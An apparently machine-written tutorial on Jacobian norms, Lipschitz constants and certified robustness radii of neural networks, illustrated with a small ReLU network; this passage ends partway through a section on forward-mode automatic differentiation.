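# Estimating input-output Jacobian norms to assess the robustness of neural networks

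## What a Jacobian norm measures

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its prediction when an input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues framed the search for a harmful alteration as a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and tried to explain it by how strongly successive layers can amplify a small change in the input.

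A prediction is robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input alters the prediction. One way to gauge robustness is to measure how fast the scores change as the input moves. The Jacobian matrix contains the partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, and a norm reduces this matrix to a single number. Computing that number at one input takes fairly little computation. However, robustness depends on every input in a neighbourhood, and an attacker can choose the worst of them.

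### The Jacobian of a small network

Let f be a network with n inputs and m outputs. Its input-output Jacobian at an input x, written J(x), is the matrix with m rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. (Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights, which form a different matrix.) Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, arrive at it by expanding the scores around x:

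f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ + remainder

Here δ is a change in the input. The remainder shrinks faster than δ, so for small enough δ the output changes by approximately the Jacobian times δ.

A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show everything that follows. It uses the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by zero:

- h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
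- h2 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h3 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1.9)
- f1 = h1 + 9 h3
- f2 = h2

The inputs come from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network is affine (it multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector) and its Jacobian stays the same. A region of the input space where no ReLU switches is called a linear piece. This network has six linear pieces in the square.

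| Linear piece | Rows of the Jacobian | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 < 0, x1 < x2 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| x1 + x2 < 0, x1 > x2 | (0, 0), (1, −1) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 25% |
| 0 < x1 + x2 < 1.9, x1 < x2 | (1, 1), (0, 0) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 24.94% |
| 0 < x1 + x2 < 1.9, x1 > x2 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1.414 | 2 | 24.94% |
| x1 + x2 > 1.9, x1 < x2 | (10, 10), (0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0.06% |
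| x1 + x2 > 1.9, x1 > x2 | (10, 10), (1, −1) | 14.14 | 14.21 | 0.06% |

The last two pieces form a small triangle in the top right corner of the square, with area 0.005 out of the square's 4. In this triangle, h3 switches on and f1 becomes ten times as steep. Nothing at an input outside the triangle indicates this change.

Software rarely needs to write out the whole matrix, because it can get the same information from two kinds of product. A Jacobian-vector product, or JVP, is J(x)v for some input direction v. It equals the directional derivative of the outputs along v, and one forward-mode pass of automatic differentiation computes it. At (0.8, 0.3), in the fourth piece of the table, the direction v = (0, 1) gives (1, −1), so as x2 rises, f1 rises and f2 falls at the same rate. A vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, is uᵀJ(x) for some output direction u. It equals the gradient of the weighted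 sum of outputs u·f(x), and one reverse-mode pass computes it. At the same input, u = (1, −1) gives (0, 2), the gradient of f1 − f2. This gradient matters more for robustness than any single row of the Jacobian, as the discussion of the safe radius below explains.

### Singular values and norms

With two inputs and two outputs, J(x) maps the unit circle to an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values of J(x). At (0.8, 0.3) both singular values are 1.414, so the ellipse is a circle and the network is equally sensitive in all directions. In the lower half of the corner triangle they are 14.14 and 1.414, and a step there along the diagonal (1, 1) moves the output ten times as far as a step of the same length perpendicular to it.

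The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. It is therefore never smaller than the spectral norm, and the gap depends on how many directions share the sensitivity. In the fourth piece, the Frobenius norm is 2 and the spectral norm is 1.414. In the corner, one direction dominates and the two norms are nearly equal.

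Large networks show both patterns. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares the singular values of four image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Barlow Twins had a flat spectrum, with similar sensitivity in many directions, whereas the singular values of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE fell quickly after the first few. For an encoder with a flat spectrum, the Frobenius norm would greatly overstate the effect of a small input change in the single most sensitive direction.

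Both norms measure changes by Euclidean length, which is often unsuitable, for instance when an attacker can alter every pixel a little. The induced norm allows other measures of length, and the one for inputs can differ from the one for outputs. It is the largest output length that J can produce from an input of length one. With Euclidean length on both sides, it equals the spectral norm. If both lengths are instead measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has induced norm 2, because it maps the input change (1, 1) to the output change (2, 0).

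When there is only one output, the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient g, and its induced norm is called the dual norm. It is the largest value of g·v over all input changes v of length one. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute values, because the worst change moves every coordinate to its limit in whichever direction increases g·v. In general, the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, the gradient (9, 11) has norm 14.21 when input changes are measured in the Euclidean norm and 20 when they are measured in the maximum norm.

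### One input, a dataset, a region

People use "the Jacobian norm of a network" to mean at least three different things, which causes much confusion. Strictly, the norm is pointwise: it is the norm of J(x) at one input x, and it varies from input to input, so a network has no single Jacobian norm.

A dataset-level figure summarizes pointwise norms over a collection of inputs, usually by their mean or maximum. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, for example, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reported a Frobenius norm over the test set of 32.9 when it was trained with no regularization and 1.1 when it was trained with a penalty on the Jacobian. Such figures are good for comparing models on inputs like those in the collection, but they may not carry over to other inputs. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* includes a sensible check for this, repeating its Jacobian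 measurements on random noise instead of photographs, and its finding held.

The mean norm can also be much smaller than the norm at the worst input. The small network's spectral norm has a uniform average of 1.08 over the square, but its largest value is 14.14.

The local Lipschitz constant is a property of a whole region X. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the region:

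L(f, X) = sup ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all x ≠ y in X

"Sup", for supremum, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The definition does not involve derivatives. "Local" means only that X need not be the entire input space. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing this constant with local Lipschitz continuity, a yes-or-no property that holds when every point has some neighbourhood with a finite constant. Practically every ReLU network has that property, and it does not indicate how large the constant is.

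The pointwise norm can be much smaller than the regional constant, as an example near the corner shows. At (0.95, 0.93) the spectral norm is 1.414, and the Jacobian predicts that adding 0.05 to both inputs will raise f1 by 0.1. In fact f1 rises by 0.82, from 1.88 to 2.70. The Jacobian is correct at the starting point, but h3 switches on only 0.014 away and changes the slope. The input has moved by about 0.071, so the ratio of output change to input change is 11.6, about eight times the norm at the starting point.

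### Why the largest norm equals the Lipschitz constant

The two ideas meet in a theorem. Over an open convex region, the local Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's induced norm, with the same measures of length in both. (Convex means that the straight segment between any two points of the region stays inside it.)

One half of the proof needs hardly any assumptions. A directional derivative is a limit of ratios of output change to input change, and no such ratio exceeds L(f, X), so no pointwise norm in the region can exceed it either. The largest norm among any set of tested inputs in the region, the sampled maximum, is therefore always a lower bound on L(f, X). Splittgerber evaluates the Jacobian at a few random points to get an initial lower bound for an exact algorithm.

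The other half follows from integrating along the segment between two points x and y. The output change from x to y is the integral of J(x + t(y − x))(y − x) over t from 0 to 1. The integrand's norm is at most the norm of the Jacobian at that point times the length of y − x, so the output change is at most the largest Jacobian norm on the segment times that length. If the segment lies inside the region, the largest norm on it is at most the supremum over the region, so the supremum times the length of y − x also bounds the output change.

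Textbook versions of the theorem assume that f has continuous derivatives, but ReLU networks have kinks where a ReLU switches. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, used the Clarke generalized Jacobian to extend the theorem to ReLU networks and any other function with a finite Lipschitz constant. A kink has no single matrix of derivatives, but there are smooth points arbitrarily close to it, each with its own Jacobian. The Clarke Jacobian at the kink is the set of all limits of these Jacobians as the smooth points approach the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At a smooth point of a ReLU network, it contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

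The point (0.5, 0.5) lies on the line where h2 switches. The second row of the Jacobian is (1, −1) on one side of the line and (0, 0) on the other, so the Clarke Jacobian at this point consists of all matrices with rows (1, 1) and (t, −t), for t between 0 and 1. On the lower edge of the corner triangle, away from the diagonal, the first row ranges from (1, 1) to (10, 10). The norm of a weighted average of matrices never exceeds the largest norm among them, so the kinks do not raise the supremum, and it is enough to search points where the ordinary Jacobian exists. For a network made of linear pieces, the constant is therefore the largest induced norm among the pieces that the region meets, which is 14.14 for the small network on the whole square.

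Jordan and Dimakis stated their theorem for any open set. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that the proof uses the segment between two arbitrary points, so the region must be convex. To handle the kinks, they replace the segment with a chain of short segments that is barely longer in total and touches the kinks only at its corners. The review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also states the equality for a convex domain. Splittgerber restates the theorem for open sets without the convexity condition, but this error doesn't affect the algorithm, whose region is a convex polyhedron.

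The theorem can fail when the region is not convex. Consider a network with one input and one output, relu(10x) − relu(10x − 1). Its output is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 10, and is 1 from x = 0.1 onwards. Let the region consist of the two flat parts between −1 and 1, excluding the slope between them. The derivative is zero everywhere in this region, but two points about 0.1 apart have outputs that differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 10. Balls and boxes are convex, so the theorem applies to them. The set of all inputs within a small distance of at least one test image is a union of balls, which is usually not convex, but the theorem still applies to each ball separately.

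Automatic differentiation can return a value outside the Clarke Jacobian at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x and so has derivative 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns 2 at x = 0. A maximum that included this point would be too large by a factor of two and would no longer be a lower bound. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this problem cannot arise in networks "in general position", roughly those whose kinks cross one another in no special way, and that the exceptions have measure zero among all settings of the weights. Randomly chosen inputs also almost never land on a kink.

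### From a norm to a safe radius

How does a bound on sensitivity become a statement about predictions? Suppose the network predicts class c at x, and let j be a rival class. The margin is g(x) = fc(x) − fj(x), the score of the predicted class minus that of the rival. The rival overtakes only if the margin falls to zero. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant of the margin itself on a ball of radius R around x. For any change δ no longer than R,

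g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as δ is shorter than g(x)/L. The safe radius is therefore the smaller of g(x)/L and R. With more than two classes one computes it for each rival and keeps the smallest.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, first proved the guarantee in this form, for scores with continuous derivatives. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof and extended it to ReLU networks. In their picture, the margin stays inside a double cone with its tip at x and sides of slope L and −L, so it cannot reach zero before the lower side does.

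The certified radius cannot exceed R, because a constant L that holds on a ball of radius R guarantees nothing outside it. A quotient of 5 from a ball of radius 1 therefore certifies a radius of only 1. Enlarging the ball raises this cap but may also raise L, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. If inputs must stay inside a box, as pixel values do, L only needs to hold on the part of the ball inside the box.

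At (0.8, 0.3) the small network has scores 1.1 and 0.5, so it predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.6. The gradient of the margin is the VJP from before, (0, 2), with norm 2. The nearest kink is 0.35 away, so the gradient is constant on a ball of radius 0.3 and L is exactly 2 there. The safe radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is also the true distance to the decision boundary, since the two scores are equal at (0.8, 0). Hein and Andriushchenko note that the bound is exact for linear classifiers, and the network is linear within this ball.

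Over the whole square, the margin's largest gradient norm is 14.21, in the lower half of the corner triangle, where the gradient is (10, 10) − (1, −1) = (9, 11). Using this as a global constant reduces the radius at (0.8, 0.3) to 0.6/14.21 = 0.042. That radius is still valid, but it is seven times too small because of a steep patch that no change of length 0.3 could reach. Hein and Andriushchenko expect good classifiers in general to have scores that are nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between classes, so a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. In their 2017 experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those derived from global constants. Global bounds for ordinary networks still have this weakness. Brau and colleagues describe the usual easily computed bound, the product of the layers' constants, as overly pessimistic, and recommend building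 networks whose constant is known by design.

Many papers use the Lipschitz constant of the full score vector rather than that of the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, divide the margin by √2 times the network's constant. The factor √2 is the Euclidean length of the output direction that defines the margin, which has 1 for the predicted class and −1 for the rival. For a general p-norm on inputs and scores, the factor is 2 to the power 1/q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Near (0.8, 0.3) the divisor is √2 × 1.414 = 2, the same as the margin's own constant, so the radius doesn't change. Over the whole square the divisor is √2 × 14.14 = 20, and the radius falls from 0.042 to 0.03. It falls because the formula assumes that the output moves in the worst direction for the margin, while in the corner it moves mostly along f1.

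The radius certifies that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball. As Brau and colleagues stress, this means that a network that is wrong at x remains wrong throughout the ball. A small radius does not prove that an attack exists, because the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

The radius is guaranteed to be safe only if L is a certified upper bound on the true constant. An overestimate makes the radius smaller than necessary, while an underestimate invalidates the guarantee. Suppose someone estimates L by sampling the square but misses the corner triangle, which covers one eight-hundredth of it. No margin gradient outside the triangle is longer than 2, so L = 2 appears to hold for the whole square. At the input (1, 0.95), the margin is 2.35, which gives a radius of 1.175. But the input (1, −0.1) is only 1.05 away, and there f1 is 0.9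 and f2 is 1.1, so the network predicts class 2. With L = 14.21, the radius would have been 0.165.

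## Choosing the output, the norm and the inputs to test

Two people can correctly measure the same network and report Jacobian norms that differ by a factor of a hundred. They may have differentiated different outputs, measured length differently, scaled the inputs differently or tested different inputs. These choices come before any computation, and a reported norm means little unless the reader knows them.

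### Logits have no natural scale

A classifier's class scores, usually called logits, are the obvious output to differentiate, but their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every logit by ten changes no prediction, because the highest logit stays the highest, but it makes every partial derivative, and therefore every norm of the Jacobian, ten times as large. At (0.8, 0.3), the small network's spectral norm rises from 1.414 to 14.14, although the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

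Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, divides all logits by one number T. As Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST*, this divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by T, so the certified radius doesn't change. Constraining the constant during training, however, changes which function the network learns. In their experiment, the best-calibrated network had a constant of about 32, while a network trained with a constant of 1 needed its logits multiplied by only 1.85 for calibration.

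Ordinary training doesn't determine the scale of the logits either. The 2020 paper *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* proves that the logits that minimize the usual training loss have no finite Lipschitz constant. Roughly, the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the logits grow. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, tends to shrink the logits, according to the same paper. So a model with a smaller logit Jacobian than another may be more robust, or it may just have smaller logits.

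Logits also have a second freedom, because adding the same function of the input to all of them changes no prediction. If we add 50·x1 to both scores of the small network, the rows of its Jacobian at (0.8, 0.3) become (51, 1) and (51, −1), and the spectral norm rises to 72.1. For a model that predicts a physical quantity, such as a temperature in degrees, neither freedom exists, so it is sensible to report the Jacobian of the raw output. For a classifier, this Jacobian is mainly useful for comparing inputs within one network.

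### Probabilities and saturation

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Its output ignores anything added to all logits alike, which removes the second freedom. If p is the vector of probabilities, the Jacobian of softmax is

B = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the input is B times the Jacobian of the logits. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the induced norm of B is at most 1/2 when one measures inputs and outputs in the same p-norm, whichever p-norm that is. Many earlier papers had used 1. The probabilities' Jacobian norm is therefore at most half that of the logits.

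It can also be far smaller. With two classes, the spectral norm of B is 2p(1 − p), which is 1/2 when the classes are equally likely and approaches zero as either probability approaches 1. Near that limit, a small change in the logits hardly changes the probabilities, which is called saturation. The table shows the effect of scaling the small network's logits at (0.8, 0.3). The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here class 1.

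| Quantity | Original | Logits × 10 | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, logits | 1.414 | 14.14 | 141.4 |
| Spectral norm, probabilities | 0.647 | 0.070 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Gradient norm, loss | 0.709 | 0.049 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Gradient norm, margin | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Margin divided by its gradient norm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Judged by its probabilities, the network on the right looks almost perfectly stable, but an input change of length 0.3 still reaches the decision boundary. At (0.8, 0), which lies on the boundary, the same tenfold rescaling raises the norm of the probabilities' Jacobian from 0.71 to 7.1 instead of lowering it. Large logits flatten the probabilities almost everywhere and concentrate the change in a thin, steep strip, so the norm at a typical data point falls while the maximum over a region rises. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) found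 this growth in the softmax that the language model GPT-2 uses to weight earlier words. When the temperature T was below 0.1, the largest sensitivity across the model's 144 attention heads grew roughly in proportion to 1/T.

Probabilities can be a better choice of output than logits for predicting generalization. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of image classifiers and found that the mean Frobenius norm of the probabilities' Jacobian tracked the gap between training and test accuracy. The logit version predicted test performance less well. These results concern ordinary test inputs, not attacks. Even on ordinary inputs, the norm for a single image can mislead, since some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*,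 later found the same problem in a language model, where a confidently wrong answer received an enormous stability score.

### The loss and the margin

The loss is a single number, so its Jacobian is one gradient. Many attacks work by increasing the loss. Computing the loss requires the correct label, unlike the other outputs. With two classes, the loss gradient is the margin's gradient times the probability of the wrong class, up to sign. It therefore vanishes when the network is confidently right, as in the table, and stays large when the network is confidently wrong.

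This problem occurs in practice. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published image classifier whose loss gradient was exactly zero in almost every coordinate, because the computer had rounded the correct class's probability to 1. A standard gradient attack failed on it. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

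The margin relates directly to the prediction. Its gradient depends on the scale of the logits, but the margin divided by its gradient norm does not, since rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) distinguishes the class margin, a difference of logits, from the input margin, the length of the smallest input change that alters the prediction. The ratio uses the class margin to estimate the input margin, in units of the input. At (0.8, 0.3) the estimate is exact. At (1, 0.95), in the steep corner, it is 0.165 although the boundary is 0.95 away, because the steep slope does not continue all the way to the boundary. The ratio can also overestimate the distance, so it is not a certified radius.

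One could instead normalize the output before differentiating. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them. This removes the dependence on the logits' scale, but adding a constant to all logits still changes the result. Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which removes both dependences but needs at least three classes. For robustness, the plain ratio is the better default because it can be read directly as a distance.

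### The Fisher metric

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose an output measure that combines logit gradients with probabilities. They start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. For a small input change δ,

KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ, with F(x) = J(x)ᵀ B J(x).

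J is the Jacobian of the logits, B is the softmax matrix from above, and F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. F equals the covariance of the classes' logit gradients, weighted by the classes' predicted probabilities. A class with predicted probability zero therefore contributes nothing, however large its logit gradient. The spectral norm of F is its largest eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is the direction in which a small step changes the predicted distribution most.

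With two classes, F is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the margin's gradient with itself, so its norm is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient norm. At (0.8, 0.3), the norm of F is 0.229 × 4 = 0.915. For a step of 0.1 towards the boundary, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0046, and the true value is 0.0047.

The logit Jacobian bounds the Fisher norm:

‖F‖₂ ≤ ‖B‖₂ ‖J‖₂² ≤ 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖J‖₂².

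Zhang and colleagues prove this in an appendix, but their main theorem omits the factor 2, which makes the bound false. The small network is a counterexample. Its ‖J‖₂² is 2, so the correct bound is 0.915, which the network attains exactly, while the main theorem's version gives 0.458. Since ‖B‖₂ never exceeds 1/2, ‖F‖₂ is also at most half of ‖J‖₂², which is a simpler bound.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a small F as a sign that a region is stable and robust. This follows only if the network's confidence is justified. Multiplying the small network's logits by five raises its Fisher norm from 0.915 to 4.5, but multiplying them by ten gives 0.99 and by a hundred gives almost zero, even though the decision boundary stays the same. The metric measures how much the predicted distribution changes, not how far an attacker must move the input to change the prediction.

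Saturation also affects how one should average. Zhang and colleagues report both the mean Fisher norm over a dataset and the mean of its reciprocal. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their VGG16 network has a mean norm of 0.09, whose reciprocal is 11, but its mean reciprocal is 97,686. A few images with almost no gradient can produce such a figure by themselves. The two averages even rank models differently: a vision transformer looks more stable than a ResNet18 by mean norm (0.61 against 0.77) and less stable by mean reciprocal (77 against 125). The mean norm is the safer of the two. (The paper also estimates F from model outputs alone and compares it with attacks.)

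### Matching the norm to the threat

The norm used for the gradient depends on how the attacker is allowed to change the input. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies the dual norm from the first section to the gradient of the loss. To first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times this dual norm. If the attacker may change every pixel by at most ε, the dual norm is the l1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) also matches the norm to the attack when it ranks images by vulnerability.

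The limit on the perturbation's size must change with the norm. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 such values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74. Using 8/255 as the Euclidean radius would understate this length by a factor of 55. Image size also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that for many standard architectures at initialization, the l1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so doubling an image's height and width doubles the norm.

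With several outputs, one must also choose a norm for the output change. If the inputs and outputs both use the maximum norm, the induced norm is the largest l1 norm of any row of the Jacobian. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) then gives a safe radius of the margin divided by twice the network's Lipschitz constant. At (0.8, 0.3) this is 0.6/(2 × 2) = 0.15, half the radius given by the margin's gradient. In *DSRNA*, Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020) average the row norms, which describes the typical output rather than the worst one. They incorrectly call the sum of the rows' Euclidean norms the Frobenius norm. For rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum is 2.83, while the Frobenius norm is 2.

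For probabilities, half the l1 norm of the change is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some outcomes to others. *MuonIO* (2026) uses this distance for language models and proves that softmax has an induced norm of at most 1 from the maximum norm to the l1 norm. So if no logit changes by more than 0.1, at most 0.05 of the probability moves.

The choice between the spectral and the Frobenius norm matters less than it seems when there are few outputs. If r is the rank of the Jacobian, which cannot exceed the number of outputs or inputs, then

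‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂.

The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and, for ten classes, at most 3.2 times as large, so it can replace the spectral norm where an upper bound is needed. Novak and colleagues instead use it to measure average sensitivity. If every input coordinate receives independent noise of variance s, the expected squared output change is s‖J‖_F². This averages over random directions, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the two bounds on the Frobenius norm imply that the worst direction moves the output between 17 and 55 times as far as a typical random direction.

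### The units of the input

Rescaling the input changes the norm, just as rescaling the output does. Suppose the two inputs of the small network were pixels. Their range from −1 to 1 is a convention. Software could also store them from 0 to 1, as whole numbers from 0 to 255, or standardized by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.577 if the pixels are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

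| Input scale | Gradient norm of the margin at (0.8, 0.3) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.0157 | 38.25 |
| Standardized | 1.155 | 0.52 |

Every row describes the same function, and the product of the two figures is always the margin, 0.6. A gradient norm of 0.0157 therefore indicates the same robustness here as one of 4. For colour images, software often divides the red, green and blue values by different standard deviations, so no single factor converts one norm into another, and a ball on the standardized scale is an ellipsoid on the original one. The simplest remedy is to treat standardization as the network's first layer and differentiate with respect to the original pixels, on the scale that defines the attacker's limit.

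### Points, balls and boxes

The norm is easiest to measure at data points, which also show how the network behaves on the kind of input it will receive in use. These points should come from held-out data, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a striking discrepancy between gradient norms on training and test images in their 2018 experiments. Data points can also make the network look more robust than it is elsewhere, because the norm tends to be lower near them. Novak and colleagues followed the Jacobian norm of a digit classifier along an ellipse through three training images and saw it fall sharply near each of them. The norm stayed level along random ellipses far from any data.

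For attacks, the natural region is a ball around each data point, measured in the attacker's norm, with the attacker's limit as its radius. Croce and Hein also require the altered input to stay in the valid domain, which for images is the box of pixel values from 0 to 1. Leaving out this requirement can make the constant much larger. In the small network, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.6 around (0.8, 0.3) reaches the steep piece near (1.2, 0.7), where the margin's gradient norm is 14.21. But no valid input in the ball lies in that piece, and the constant on the part of the ball inside the valid square is 2.

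Estimating the largest Jacobian norm over a whole box of possible inputs gives one constant that applies to every data point, including those not yet collected. But the box consists almost entirely of inputs that look like noise, and the constant has to be large enough to cover the steepest of them. This approach therefore suits a controller with a few sensors, where any combination of readings might occur, better than an image classifier.

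### Language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so the output has no derivative with respect to them. But the model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and every later step is differentiable, so researchers take derivatives with respect to the embeddings. For example, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the full Jacobian of the logits at every position with respect to the embedding at every position to study how strongly each token influences the output.

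But an attacker or a careless user changes tokens, and swapping one token for another makes the embedding jump. If two tokens had the embeddings −0.5 and 0.5 in the network relu(10x) − relu(10x − 1) from the first section, the derivative would be zero at both, yet swapping one for the other would change the output from 0 to 1. Conversely, the output may change steeply in a direction that leads to no other token. A Lipschitz constant that held along the whole segment between two embeddings would bound the effect of a swap. Inserting or deleting a token changes the length of the sequence, so no segment connects the original input to the changed one.

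*Beyond Confidence* (2026), *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) and *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made quite different choices.

| Study | Input | Output | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobian Scopes* | Embedding of each token | Final hidden state, projected on one direction | Euclidean norm of the resulting gradient |
| *Beyond Confidence* | Final hidden state | Next-token probabilities | Frobenius |
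| Xu and colleagues | Embedding of each token | Cross-entropy loss | Euclidean, as mean and maximum over tokens |

*Jacobian Scopes* estimates which tokens in a text drive a prediction. The Jacobian of the final hidden state, from which the model computes its logits, has thousands of rows, so the method projects it onto a single direction and needs only one VJP. The direction can be that of one target token's logit, that of the model's confidence, or the one in which the hidden state most affects the predicted distribution (the leading eigenvector of a Fisher matrix built from the same B as above). The study checked the scores against discrete changes by removing tokens. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the confidence and Fisher versions significantly outperformed established gradient methods. Gradients at embeddings can evidently help rank tokens by influence, but this is a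 weaker requirement than bounding the effect of changing a token.

*Beyond Confidence* differentiates only the last step, from hidden state to probabilities. The norm then has an exact formula and takes little compute, but it omits every layer through which a change in the prompt would have to pass. The paper's stability score is a tolerance divided by the Frobenius norm, so it rises when the norm shrinks. This happens both when the output saturates, with nearly all the probability on one token, and when the probability is spread thinly over many tokens. On one arithmetic problem, a prompt that led to the right answer scored 8.20, while another that made the model confidently wrong scored 49,450. Across 309 varied prompts, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens.

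Xu and colleagues study quantization, which stores a model's weights with very few bits to save memory. They chose the loss as the output because its Jacobian is one gradient per token instead of a huge matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, nearly all tokens had gradient norms below 0.02, but a few had much larger norms, which determined the maximum. At 3 bits per weight the norms rose noticeably, although the loss had barely changed. To relate the gradients to actual text, they treat adding a token w to the context c as a step with effect f(c + w) − f(c), which they approximate by the gradient times w. The exact difference is well defined and easy to compute, but the approximation is only an analogy, because adding a token is not a small movement of the embeddings already there.

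## Computing the norm at one input by automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives of a program by applying the chain rule to each of its elementary operations. It uses only the values computed at one input, without a second input nearby, so at a smooth point its only error is rounding. For a classifier with a few outputs, it gives the whole Jacobian with little computation, and the Frobenius and spectral norms can be calculated from that. For models with thousands of outputs, the norms need to be estimated. Random projection estimates the Frobenius norm and can err in either direction. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm and can only underestimate it, which makes the estimate useful as a lower bound.

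### Forward and reverse mode

At the input (1, 0.95), in the steep corner of the small network, all three ReLUs are on and the Jacobian has rows (10, 10) and (1, −1).

Forward mode carries a derivative along with every value. A convenient notation is the dual number a + bε, in which a is the value, b is its derivative and ε² counts as zero. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, call these the canonical number system for implementing forward mode. To differentiate along v = (1, 0), start with x1 = 1 + 1ε and x2 = 0.95 + 0ε and run the network as usual:

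- h1 = relu(x1 + x2) = 1.95 + 1ε
- h2 = relu(x1 − x2) = 0.05 + 1ε
- h3 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1.9) = 0.05 + 1ε
- f1 = h1 + 9 h3 = 2.4 + 10ε
- f2 = h2 = 0.05 + 1ε

The ε parts of the outputs, (10, 1), are the JVP, which here is the first column of the Jacobian. A second pass with v = (0, 1) gives the second column, (10, −1).

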